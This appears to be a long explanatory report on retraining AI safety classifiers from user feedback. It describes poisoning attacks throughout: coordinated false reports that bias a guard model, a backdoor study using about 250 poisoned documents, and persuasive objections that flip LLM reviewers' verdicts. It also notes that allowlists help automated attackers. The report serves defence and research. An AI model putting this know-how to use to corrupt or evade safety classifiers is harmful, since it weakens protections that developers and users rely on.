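On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 80.5% when the annotator only disagreed. It fell to about 71% when the annotator also gave the reason, about 72% when they gave the rule, and 63.4% when they gave both. The other models did worse.

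| Model | Accuracy before the objection | After simple disagreement | After the most damaging objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

With only two possible answers, a model with less than 50% accuracy gave the annotator's wrong answer more often than the right one. Claude 4.5 was the most accurate model at first but one of the easiest to sway, so a developer can't choose a reviewing model by its ordinary accuracy. A bigger model isn't necessarily safer. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate before the strongest objection (78.8%) and the least accurate after it (19.6%). The smallest was still 42.6% accurate afterwards, but mainly because it labelled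 nearly everything hateful.

Most of the models were easier to push towards "hateful" than towards "normal", but Llama-3.1-8B was easier to push towards "normal". On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the combined objection cut the four main models' accuracy on normal texts by an average of 69.7% from its starting level, and on hateful texts by 23.1%. If safety classifiers behave similarly, one reviewing model might reject false complaints about blocks but accept false reports of missed harm, and another might do the opposite, so a developer would need to test for both.

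Lu and colleagues also tested honest objections, in which the annotator supported the right answer. These raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Social Bias Inference Corpus from 75.9% to 97.3%, but false objections of the same form cut it to 22.3%. The model was mostly adopting the annotator's view, right or wrong. A model that defers like this to a user's explanation adds very little when it reviews the user's report. The researchers ran this comparison only on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, so GPT-5.1 may be better at telling honest corrections from false ones.

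Simple defences helped only partly. Telling Qwen3-8B to ignore the annotator's opinion and judge the text afresh raised its accuracy on the same corpus from 22.3% to 44.3%, but Gemma4-E4B gained only about two percentage points. A neutral request to reconsider lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy further. This is another reason for a reviewing model, like a human reviewer, to judge the request before seeing the user's explanation. If the explanation then changes the verdict, a person should review the case.

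Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of this task, worked much better. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 87.6% before the combined objection and 84.6% after it. However, a model that had learned to ignore every objection would also pass this test, and it would be useless for reviewing appeals. A developer who uses this defence should therefore check that the model still accepts honest corrections.

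The study is weaker evidence about retraining, because Lu and colleagues measured how an objection changes a model's verdict on one text and did not train a classifier on the false verdicts. The setting also favoured the attacker. The objection appeared to come from a trained annotator, and the models might give less weight to one from an anonymous user. Whether a text is hate speech is also more open to argument than whether it is a recipe for a nerve agent. The models tested, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

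The results still suggest a stress test for the worked example. The combined objection cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on hateful posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus by 28% from its starting level. If persuasive explanations led each reviewer to accept 28% of the poisoner's 500 reports instead of 10%, two reviewers would both accept about 39 of them, and a third of all the accepted labels would be wrong. With grouping and 10 cases to review, the share would be 1.5%. Letting fewer false reports reach reviewers therefore protects the service even when reviewers are easy to persuade.

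### Why a small percentage may still be too much

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a reason to doubt that wrong labels are harmless as long as they make up less than, say, 1% of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, the largest about 20 times as big as the smallest. They added documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

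A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

These experiments tested pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Retraining a guard model on user reports is closer to fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues tested on a smaller scale. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

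Neither experiment shows that 250 false reports would corrupt a safety classifier. The researchers wrote both the poisoned text and the answers the model should learn, whereas someone filing a false report writes only the text and needs a reviewer to mislabel it. They also trained the model to respond to one trigger, which may be easier than making a classifier more lenient on a whole subject. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

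But a percentage limit is a poor safety margin. If the invented service trains on a million labels, a 1% limit would allow 10,000 wrong ones, and a few hundred on the same subject would go unnoticed. A backdoor would also be hard to detect from the classifier's usual error rates, because it has almost no effect when the trigger is absent. It would be better to count the accepted labels from each source and for each narrow kind of request, and to investigate when a count jumps.

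With two reviewers and no grouping, the campaign gets about five false labels accepted a day, or 250 in 50 days. Grouping cuts this to one every ten days, so reaching 250 would take almost seven years.

### Breaking the link between report and result

Bursztein's main advice on feedback is never to let it lead directly to a penalty. A company should first check that the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals. For a safety classifier, this means someone should adjudicate a report before it is added to the training data or used to change a threshold or unblock a request.

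People file false reports to exploit systems that respond automatically, as Instagram's copyright complaints show. PetaPixel's *Scammers Are Extorting Instagram Users With Bogus Copyright Strikes* (September 2026) summarised a BBC investigation into criminals who file false claims against large accounts and demand money to withdraw them. The owner of a history page told the BBC that he had received dozens of obviously fake complaints that year. Instagram took his account down after repeated claims, and appeals took weeks, so he paid one extorter $50, but more claims followed immediately.

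Meta restored the content and said that it had added protections to the affected accounts. Digital Trends' *Instagram scammers are holding creators’ accounts hostage with copyright strikes* reports that the company did not announce a broader fix. The number of claims alone was enough to get the account suspended, even if the claims were unconvincing. A classifier retrained every night on the day's complaints would be open to the same kind of abuse.

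Reviewing reports before they can change the classifier delays fixes for honest users, who keep running into a mistake while their reports wait for a reviewer and then for the next version.

Delay has some value as a defence, though. A service could hold accepted labels for 30 days, check them for unusual patterns, and then train on them as a batch. A burst of 500 false reports a day would stand out at once, but a slow campaign of 15 a day would not, because the usual daily total of 148 varies by about 12 through chance alone. Over 30 days, the campaign would add 450 reports to a normal total of about 4,440, which varies by only about 67. Real traffic is less regular than this, because a news story or a new product can also bring in hundreds of reports. An unusual total should therefore lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection. Batches also make it harder for poisoners to work out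 which of their reports had an effect.

Some campaigns will still get through, and the developer may discover one only months later. A provenance record lets the developer undo the damage. It lists the report, account, reviewers, version of the written policy and batch behind each training label. If the developer discovers that 60 accounts belonged to one poisoner, it can find every label they contributed, have people check those labels again, and retrain without the wrong ones. It has to retrain as well as delete the wrong labels because the current classifier has already learned from them.

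Provenance records reduce users' privacy because the service has to store who asked which question for as long as it uses the resulting label. This conflicts with promises to delete data after 30 days or a year. The service can reduce the risk by replacing account names with random codes and storing the key that matches codes to accounts separately, under tighter access. But if it deletes a user's entry from the key when she closes her account, it can no longer connect her reports to a campaign discovered later.

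### Limiting what one source can do

Bursztein also recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A company can limit how many examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each further example from the same user. On Instagram, many of the false claims against the history page arrived at once from a single email address, and even a crude limit would have caught them.

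Giving less weight to each additional report from the same account mainly hurts people whom the classifier often gets wrong. If the first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, a virologist who reports 40 wrong blocks gets a total weight of 4.3. An attacker who files 500 false reports from one account gets only 6.8, so the rule works well against him. But if he files one report from each of 500 accounts, he gets the full 500, and the rule reduces only the virologist's influence.

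A fairer rule would limit how many labels from one account can enter the training data but let users file as many reports as they like. Reviewers could then read all 40 of the virologist's reports, notice that the classifier misjudges a whole area of virology, and look for the same mistakes elsewhere.

Limits per account work only if accounts are hard to get. Bursztein writes that widespread limits of this kind helped create an active black market in accounts and internet addresses. A service can make accounts harder to get by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document before accepting reports. But this would exclude some people with good reason to stay anonymous, and the blocked questions they would report only anonymously may be the ones the developer should hear about. Verification also fails against real people who work together, as the Vietnamese network did. A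 service could use verification to decide which reports to read first, while still reading some from unverified accounts.

Robust aggregation, a more technical defence, means combining data so that a few bad sources can't determine the result. For instance, the service could divide its accepted reports into 50 parts, keeping all the reports from one account in the same part. It would then train 50 classifiers, each on the ordinary training data plus one part, and let them vote. A poisoner with 10 accounts can influence at most 10 of the classifiers. If 40 would otherwise vote to block a harmful request and 10 to allow it, he can at most narrow the vote to 30 against 20, and the service still blocks the request.

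With 500 accounts, he could reach every part, and the guarantee would disappear. Training and running 50 classifiers is also expensive, especially if they are guard models with billions of parameters. The greatest drawback is that the method can't distinguish a lone poisoner from a lone expert. Only one of the 50 classifiers would learn from the virologist's reports, and the other 49 could outvote it even if she were right every time. A group of reviewers who know the subject would serve her better.

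All these defences can backfire if the developer assumes that whoever benefits from a false report must have sent it. Bursztein describes attackers who promoted legitimate content with fake activity to hide their tracks or to get innocent users penalised. Someone could similarly flood a service with crude complaints about blocked virology questions so that the developer would dismiss genuine ones from virologists. The developer should discard the false reports and judge the rest on their content.

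### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic has made some attacks cost money. In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge API customers for requests that its classifiers refused before the model produced any output, and these refusals did not count against rate limits. Anthropic now counts all such refusals against rate limits and charges for those in three categories: biology, frontier LLM development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Those for cybersecurity and general harms remain free. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

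An attacker who sends thousands of variations of a prompt now pays for each one in these categories, even if none of them works. The charge mainly affects people who probe the classifier. Filing a false report is still free, but a poisoner who wants to report 500 blocks must first send 500 requests that get blocked, so the charge raises his costs too. For short questions, the extra cost is probably too small to matter to an organised group. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation uses 412 input tokens (the word fragments by which the company bills) and no output tokens.

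Honest users also pay when the classifier wrongly refuses a request. A biologist who attaches a long paper to her question is charged for the paper's full text. If the request then falls back to another model, she also pays for that model's answer, and a credit covers only part of the cost of switching. According to Anthropic's documentation, beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the biology classifier.

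Anthropic defends its choice of categories by saying that they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That is a sensible way to choose, but a low rate doesn't mean that most of the people charged are attackers. If a biology classifier at the invented service wrongly blocked 20 of the day's 999,000 acceptable requests and rightly blocked five harmful ones, its false-positive rate would be 0.002%, but honest users would make up 80% of those charged. Anthropic would have to publish its precision in each category to show what share of the people charged are attackers.

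The charge also gives the company a little revenue from its own mistakes, which it could correct by refunding users when reviewers accept their reports. A refund would encourage honest users to report mistakes that they now ignore. It would also give other people a small reason to file false reports, so the company would need to keep the refund no larger than the charge.

### Trusted flaggers and repeat offenders in EU law

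The Digital Services Act deals with both reliable and unreliable reporters. Article 22 requires online platforms to handle reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers" first and without undue delay. The national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, gives this status to organisations that show they have expertise in finding illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and report carefully, accurately and objectively. Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year on the notices they have sent.

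A trusted flagger's notices get priority, but the platform still decides whether they are right. If the platform finds that a flagger has sent a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it has to tell the regulator. The regulator suspends the flagger's status if it opens an investigation, and can withdraw that status permanently.

If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. Before suspending anyone, the platform must consider the number of unfounded submissions, their share of everything the person submitted, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. It must explain its misuse policy in its terms and conditions, including how long suspensions last. It must also suspend users who frequently post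 manifestly illegal content.

These articles, like the Act's rules on complaints, probably don't apply to private chatbot conversations, but a chatbot company could borrow from both. It could prioritize reports from a child-protection charity or a biosecurity institute in that organization's own field, which would help it find harms the classifier missed. Reviewers would still have to check these reports against the written policy, because anyone who took over the organization's account would have a very effective way to poison the classifier.

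The word "manifestly" in Article 23 protects honest users. Someone whose reports reviewers have rejected 19 times out of 20 may just disagree with the policy, and if reviewers had to think hard about those cases, the reports were not manifestly unfounded. The warning gives such a person a chance to stop before losing access to the complaints system. Article 23 is weak against coordinated false reports because it applies to each person separately. If a poisoner spreads 500 false reports over 500 accounts, no account submits them frequently, so the platform has to find the connection between the accounts before it can suspend them.

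## Changing the classifier in response to reports

With two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, the invented service accepts about 98 reports a day, nearly all about requests it should not have blocked. The developer can respond by moving the threshold, adding a rule beside the classifier, fine-tuning it on the reports, or rewriting the policy and training on new examples of it. The table compares these changes and gives rough times, measured from when reviewers accept the reports.

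| Change | Time needed | Requests affected | How to undo it | Damage from a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Minutes | All those scoring between the old threshold and the new one | Move it back | Little, because nothing trains on the label |
| Add a reviewed rule | Hours or days | Those that match the rule | Delete the rule | Every matching request may get the wrong decision |
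| Fine-tune on reports | Days or weeks | The reported ones and others like them, though nobody can say in advance exactly which | Restore the old version, or retrain without the bad labels | The classifier may repeat the mistake on similar requests |
| Rewrite the policy and retrain | Weeks | A whole subject | Restore the old policy and the old version | Little from one report, but a lot from a badly written rule |

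### Moving the threshold

The pharmacy student's question scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.95 could let the service answer her within minutes, and the developer could undo the change just as quickly. But every other request that scores between 0.90 and 0.95 would also get through, whatever its subject.

Suppose that 2,495 of the service's 4,995 daily wrong blocks fall in that range, along with 60 of its 950 correct ones. The change would halve the wrong blocks to 2,500 and raise precision from 16% to 26%. It would also lower recall from 95% to 89%, so the number of harmful requests the service misses would rise from 50 a day to 110. The service would let through one more harmful request for every 42 wrong blocks it avoided. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is.

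User reports would make the change look better than it is. If 2% of wrongly blocked users and 5% of rightly blocked ones still complained, complaints about blocks would fall from 148 a day to about 95, while the 60 extra misses would add roughly one report. A developer who judged the change by complaints would probably raise the threshold again. An audit sample guards against this, and it takes little work here because reviewers can read requests from the affected range before the threshold changes. A random sample of 500 of the day's 2,555 requests in that range would contain about 12 harmful ones.

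Raising the threshold doesn't fix mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that many wrong blocks may score 0.99, so they would remain at any usable threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each rule in the policy gives the developer more precise control. The developer could then raise the threshold for "poisons and toxic doses" without changing the one for explosives.

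Changing the threshold is the right fix when an audit shows that mistakes cluster just above it. Lowering it after a serious miss also limits the damage while the developer prepares a slower fix. The developer has to set the threshold again after every retraining, because the new version's scores may be higher or lower than the old one's.

### Fine-tuning on adjudicated reports

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used production traffic to train its moderation classifiers. Random sampling found very few examples of some rare kinds of harmful content, so the team used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which requests people label next. This method doesn't require user reports, but it relies on the current model to find good candidates.

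Reports would add few examples by comparison. Over 30 days, the invented service collects about 2,950 accepted labels. If its training set has a million examples, that is 0.3%, and retraining may barely change the classifier. The developer could give each new label ten times the normal weight, raising the reports' share to about 3%. But about 41 of the 2,950 labels are wrong, and they would then count as much as 410 wrong labels at normal weight. It would be safer to reserve the extra weight for rare subjects where reviewers with the right expertise have confirmed the label, and to correct for the remaining noise as described earlier.

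A model trained only on new examples may also lose abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. User reports make this worse because nearly all of them are labeled "acceptable", and a classifier can fit them most easily by blocking less of everything.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested different mixtures of training data on a guard model from the Chinese security company Sangfor. One test case was role-play, in which an attacker places a harmful request in a fictional scene. The original guard caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, so its mistakes were mostly wrong blocks, as in the invented service's reports.

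Language models wrote 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful, and the guard classified each one eight times. An example counted as hard if the guard misclassified it at least once or if its average confidence was 80% or lower. The researchers then retrained the guard on different selections of these examples.

| New role-play examples used | Number | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
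| None (original guard) | 0 | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard ones only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard ones, plus easy ones that are mostly harmless | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard ones, plus easy ones that are mostly harmful | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training on the hard examples alone fixed most of the wrong blocks but lowered recall by eight points. (That version's reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, implies an even larger loss.) Adding easy examples, mainly harmful ones that the guard already recognised, restored recall with little more than half of the new data. Accepted user reports are all hard examples, since the classifier got them all wrong. A developer who fine-tunes only on reports should expect a similar loss, and can prevent it by adding harmful requests that the classifier already blocks.

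Sangfor also keeps the examples from every earlier round and trains a fresh model on the whole collection each time. This takes more computing than continuing to train the current version, but it helps the classifier retain what it learned in earlier rounds. If a round goes badly, the company can drop it without carrying its effects into later models.

A classifier can learn the wrong rule from a correctly labelled example. From the student's question, it might learn to allow anything that mentions painkillers. Developers can prevent this by adding near neighbours, which are similar requests on both sides of the boundary. For example, they could add an acceptable request about how long to wait between doses and a harmful one about how to hide an overdose in someone's food. For the same reason, when Ming and colleagues trained the guard on a new kind of harm, such as promoting gambling, they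 used harmless examples on the same topic. If the harmless examples had been unrelated, the guard could have told them apart from the harmful ones by topic alone. Reviewers need to check the labels on these borderline requests with particular care.

Fine-tuning suits mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence and repeats across many wordings. The written policy must already settle the correct label, because more labels won't fix a faulty policy.

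### Rewriting the policy: Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026

Sometimes a rule is so broad that reviewers keep upholding blocks nobody wanted. Users' reports of these blocks are invalid under the rule, so they never reach the training data. The developer then has to change the rule, generate new examples from it and retrain, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 in June. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, in the company's assessments, the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Dangerous work is also hard to tell from legitimate work. For instance, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks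 or months, so it accepted many false positives and sent those queries to a less capable model.

Complaints came quickly, some of them about questions like "What is protein?" Goldman reported that AI researchers also accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over its hidden safeguard. The company soon called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

In July, within a month of the launch, Anthropic made its cybersecurity safeguards stricter while under pressure to loosen a different classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks a technique from an Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as benign activity, so these flags are mistakes by the company's own rules. Anthropic (2026) promised to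 reduce them.

The biology classifier changed in August, after several weeks of work:

1. Anthropic rewrote the constitution, describing in detail the benign uses that the classifier should allow.
2. It asked a range of internal and external experts for feedback on the changes.
3. It developed new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

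In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected the largest drops in everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and in biology lessons. It also expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Raising the classifier's threshold could also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let through dual-use requests along with harmless ones. Anthropic retrained the classifier to separate the two more accurately, but kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

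The 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't show how far false positives fell, because some of the fallbacks may have been correct. Suppose that 1,000 biology requests a day fell back before the update and 150 did afterwards, and that the policy covers 100 of the original 1,000. If the new classifier still catches all 100, false positives fell from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it catches only 60, they fell from 900 to 90, or by 90%, and it now misses 40 requests it should stop. Anthropic's check on harmful content makes a large loss of recall less likely, but the company gave no number for it.

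Some users probably noticed no improvement. In August, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Under that policy, a toxicologist's report of such a fallback would be invalid, even if her work was reasonable.

Anthropic credits the rewritten constitution and the experts for the improvement, and mentions users only when it asks them to keep sending feedback. User reports may well have shown which everyday questions needed an exception, but the company doesn't say so. The case is weak evidence for retraining on reports, though it is good evidence that a developer can remove most of a classifier's unwanted activity in under two months by rewriting its policy.

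Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards. In its summary of the programme, Anthropic lists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. By September, the company counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which suggests that the improvement lasted.

Changing the policy has a much broader effect than adding a single report to the training data, because one exception can be used to generate thousands of examples, including questions that no user has asked yet. It also makes poisoning harder, since a false report has no effect unless it persuades the people who write the rules. But a badly worded exception has an equally broad effect. If the invented service added an exception for "questions about medicine doses", the classifier would allow the student's question and perhaps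 also the one about hiding an overdose in someone's food. Accepted reports are useful for testing whether a classifier trained on synthetic examples can handle the way people actually write.

### LiSA: a fixed classifier with a memory of its mistakes

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and give it extra instructions when it decides. This works for guard models that read instructions in a prompt, and it avoids retraining altogether. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, designed such a system for AI agents, whose mistakes can leak private data or block legitimate work. The researchers, from Google and Seoul National University, wanted it to cope with user reports that are few and sometimes wrong. It works in a daily cycle:

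1. During the day, the guard allows or refuses each request, and the system stores every reported mistake with its corrected label.
2. At the end of the day, a more capable model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules. One of the paper's examples allows people in confidential jobs to share information that is already public.
3. The system merges rules that say nearly the same thing and keeps a count of the evidence for and against each one.
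4. It also groups similar cases. If a group contains both labels, it writes narrower local rules for each side. Mentioning that a friend attended a lecture may be fine for an ordinary public talk, for instance, but not for a fringe event.
5. When a new request arrives, the system looks for similar rules and adds at most two broad and two local ones to the guard's prompt. If it finds none, the guard decides alone.

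A broad rule has to earn its place in the prompt. If s pieces of evidence support it and c contradict it, its confidence score is:

confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the evidence so far. The system uses a rule only if its score reaches 0.55, which means there is at most a 5% chance that the rule's true accuracy is below 0.55. If nothing contradicts the rule, its score is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of supporting reports. One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549, which is just short of the threshold, and five give 0.61, which is enough. With one contradiction, the rule needs about seven supporting reports. Simple accuracy would give an uncontradicted rule the same perfect score whether it had one supporting report or fifty.

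Local rules skip this test because they are meant to flag that similar cases have had opposite outcomes. The guard receives the evidence for and against each rule and makes its own decision.

Kim and colleagues simulated the feedback. They used two sets of privacy decisions and AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. The guard handled 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days, and after each day the researchers tested it on separate cases. They measured macro-F1, which averages the following score over the two labels, "allow" and "refuse":

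F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the final results with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard. For the last two columns, the researchers flipped some of the reported labels at random.

| Method | All labels correct | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
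| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules helped a lot when every label was correct, but one wrong label could create a rule that caused many later mistakes. Performance fell less with past cases because a wrong label affected only similar requests. LiSA kept most of its gain even with a fifth of the labels flipped. At that noise level, its score fell to 0.854 without the confidence test, and judging rules by simple accuracy instead gave 0.883. When all the labels were correct, the test made little difference and the local rules contributed most. Removing them lowered the score to 0.931.

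These numbers are impressive for a method that involves no retraining, but they come from simulated users who reported every mistake. Real users almost never report the harmful requests that the guard lets through.

The wrong labels were also unusual. The simulation included only reports of genuine mistakes, then flipped some of their labels. Since there are only two labels, a flipped label matches the guard's original wrong decision. The experiment had no reports like the invented service's 48 invalid ones, which dispute correct blocks.

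The confidence test also has a weakness: it counts every report in that day's batch with the same corrected label as support for a new rule, even if the report was about something else. Nearly all of the invented service's 98 accepted reports have the label "acceptable", so any new rule that allowed something would start with over 90 supporting reports and pass immediately. A developer who borrows the method should count only adjudicated reports on the rule's own subject, and at most one from each account. Even then, five coordinated accounts could be enough to pass a rule if their reports got past the reviewers.

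Kim and colleagues warn that live reports may be delayed, related to one another or systematically wrong. They present the experiments as controlled evidence for the mechanism, which is a fair description.

### Rules that people review, and rules that misfire

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber in which people control every change. Each of the company's AI agents has an allowlist, a written list of what users may ask it to do. A language model reads each request together with the list and answers "allow" or "block". Uber also tried fine-tuned classifiers, but they did worse on agents that were not in their training data and needed retraining whenever an agent's job changed.

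A separate program groups the mistakes that reviewers have confirmed and proposes edits for a new draft of the list. It can't change the labels or approve its own proposal. A person has to approve each draft before it can affect users, and if the draft causes trouble, the company goes back to the previous list.

To measure the effect, the researchers built a benchmark of 2,180 mostly synthetic messages for four imaginary agents, which handled office work, Slack, banking and travel. On the 2,000 messages with a single clear intent, a judge given only a general description of the agent was right 85.7% of the time. With an allowlist, it was right 93.2% of the time. The researchers then studied its mistakes and refined the wording once, and accuracy rose to 95.9%. The share of unwanted requests that got through fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrong blocks stayed just under 4%.

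Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment using separate parts of the benchmark for revising and testing the list, because testing it on the same messages that prompted the revision would overstate its accuracy. Accuracy on unseen messages still rose from 91.9% to 96.1%, and then to 96.7% after another revision. The last revision let fewer unwanted requests through, but wrong blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

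Adding a blocklist of forbidden requests made the results worse overall. It cut the unwanted requests that got through from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised wrong blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%. A developer who responds to each report of a missed harm by adding another prohibition could easily get the same result.

The mistakes in these tests came from a benchmark with known answers, not from users. Uber does use confirmed mistakes from live traffic. It says its deployed system wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate requests and lets through under 2% of unwanted ones, but these self-reported figures don't show how much the feedback contributed. An allowlist also suits a narrow agent much better than a general chatbot, because Uber can list most of what a ride-booking assistant should do, whereas the acceptable questions a student might ask are too varied to list in full.

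Written rules are also a security risk, because people can read them. In Uber's tests, automated attackers gained the most from having the exact list of allowed requests. With that list, the most capable attacker got past the guard in up to 15% of attempts, compared with at most 10% in the other scenarios.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, studied a much larger memory, with over 105,000 short pieces of advice drawn from past moderation decisions. The advice came from about 300,000 examples that a business had labelled, not from user reports. For each new message, the system adds the ten most relevant pieces of advice to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then places the message in a detailed hierarchy of harms or labels it benign.

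On 1,500 test messages based on real production traffic, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 82.1%. Most of that gain came from naming the right kind of harm, so the method improves blocking far less than the accuracy figure suggests. For detecting whether a message was harmful at all, recall rose from 95.7% to 98.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 6.4% to 7.1%. At the invented service, the same changes would catch 31 more harmful requests a day and wrongly block about 7,000 more acceptable ones. The increase in false positives is uncertain because it amounts to about four of the 566 benign messages.

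A stored rule can over-trigger on benign messages. One person wrote about being exhausted and crying at a desk without anyone noticing. The model correctly called this benign without the memory, but with the memory, the system could retrieve cases about mental-health risk that also involved loneliness, and the model then treated ordinary sadness as something more serious. Similarly, a question about whether a poor family background affects dating could match a rule about discrimination. Each rule was reasonable for the cases it came from, but its conditions were too broad.

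Accuracy peaked at ten pieces of advice per message and fell to 79.2% with thirty. Including a compressed summary in every prompt gave lower accuracy (69.4%) and slightly lower recall (94.7%), but also a lower false-positive rate (5.2%). The summary could therefore be the better choice for a service whose users mostly complain about wrong blocks.

Reviewed rules are a good choice when a mistake needs fixing within a day or two, or when customers have different policies. The invented service could add a rule that allows questions about the maximum safe dose of common medicines, and test it on similar harmful requests before using it. The rule should name its exceptions and have an expiry date, so that old rules don't pile up and conflict. Once a retrained classifier handles these questions correctly without the rule, the developer can delete it.

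### Finding errors without waiting for reports

Sangfor, whose training data is described above, has automated most of the work between finding a weakness and releasing a new guard. Ming and colleagues report that the company's security team used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat and could handle three or four a month. The new system has been the company's main way of updating the guard since April 2026.

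A round can begin with a new jailbreak technique, which the team collects from clients, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. It can also begin with a kind of harm that the guard never learned about. Customers notice some of these. A bank, for example, might find that the guard lets through requests for help with gambling. To find others, the system measures how unlike the training data each message is:

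novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 closest training examples

Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings are similar. The system keeps messages that are more unusual than 99% of the training data and groups them by subject. Once a group has at least 30 members, a person decides whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise.

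If the person confirms a problem, software does the rest. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, other checks remove faulty ones, and the system selects a mixture and trains a new 1.7-billion-parameter guard. What happens next depends on the F1 score, here out of 100:

- Below 90 on the new threat, the system writes fresh training data.
- With at least 95 on the new threat, and no loss of more than 5 points on any earlier one, the new guard can replace the old.
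- Anything in between goes through a further stage of reinforcement learning, which concentrates on the remaining mistakes and penalises missed harms more than wrong blocks.

If a second attempt also fails, people take over. A normal round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work, and the extra training stage adds eight hours.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. Ming and colleagues examined six of the threats in detail, with test sets made mostly from production traffic. F1 rose from 21.6 to 99.0 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. For gambling, recall rose from 43% to 99% and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. The final guard also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks published by other researchers, none of which it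 had been trained on.

The guard kept its old skills as it learned new ones. After six rounds, it scored at least 96 on each of the six threats. On six general safety benchmarks, five scores rose and the sixth fell by 0.2 points. A rival method, AdaptiveGuard, retrains only when a detector flags abnormal-looking input. It scored 18.8 on the sovereignty misinformation because the messages read like ordinary text and the detector never flagged them.

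This is the strongest evidence here that feedback from live use can improve a safety classifier quickly, since the weaknesses were real and the guard was in production. But the guard was trained on synthetic examples, and the results come from the company that sells the product. A weakness counted as "dealt with" if the guard passed the system's own tests, whether or not attackers gave up. So far the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't protect against attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

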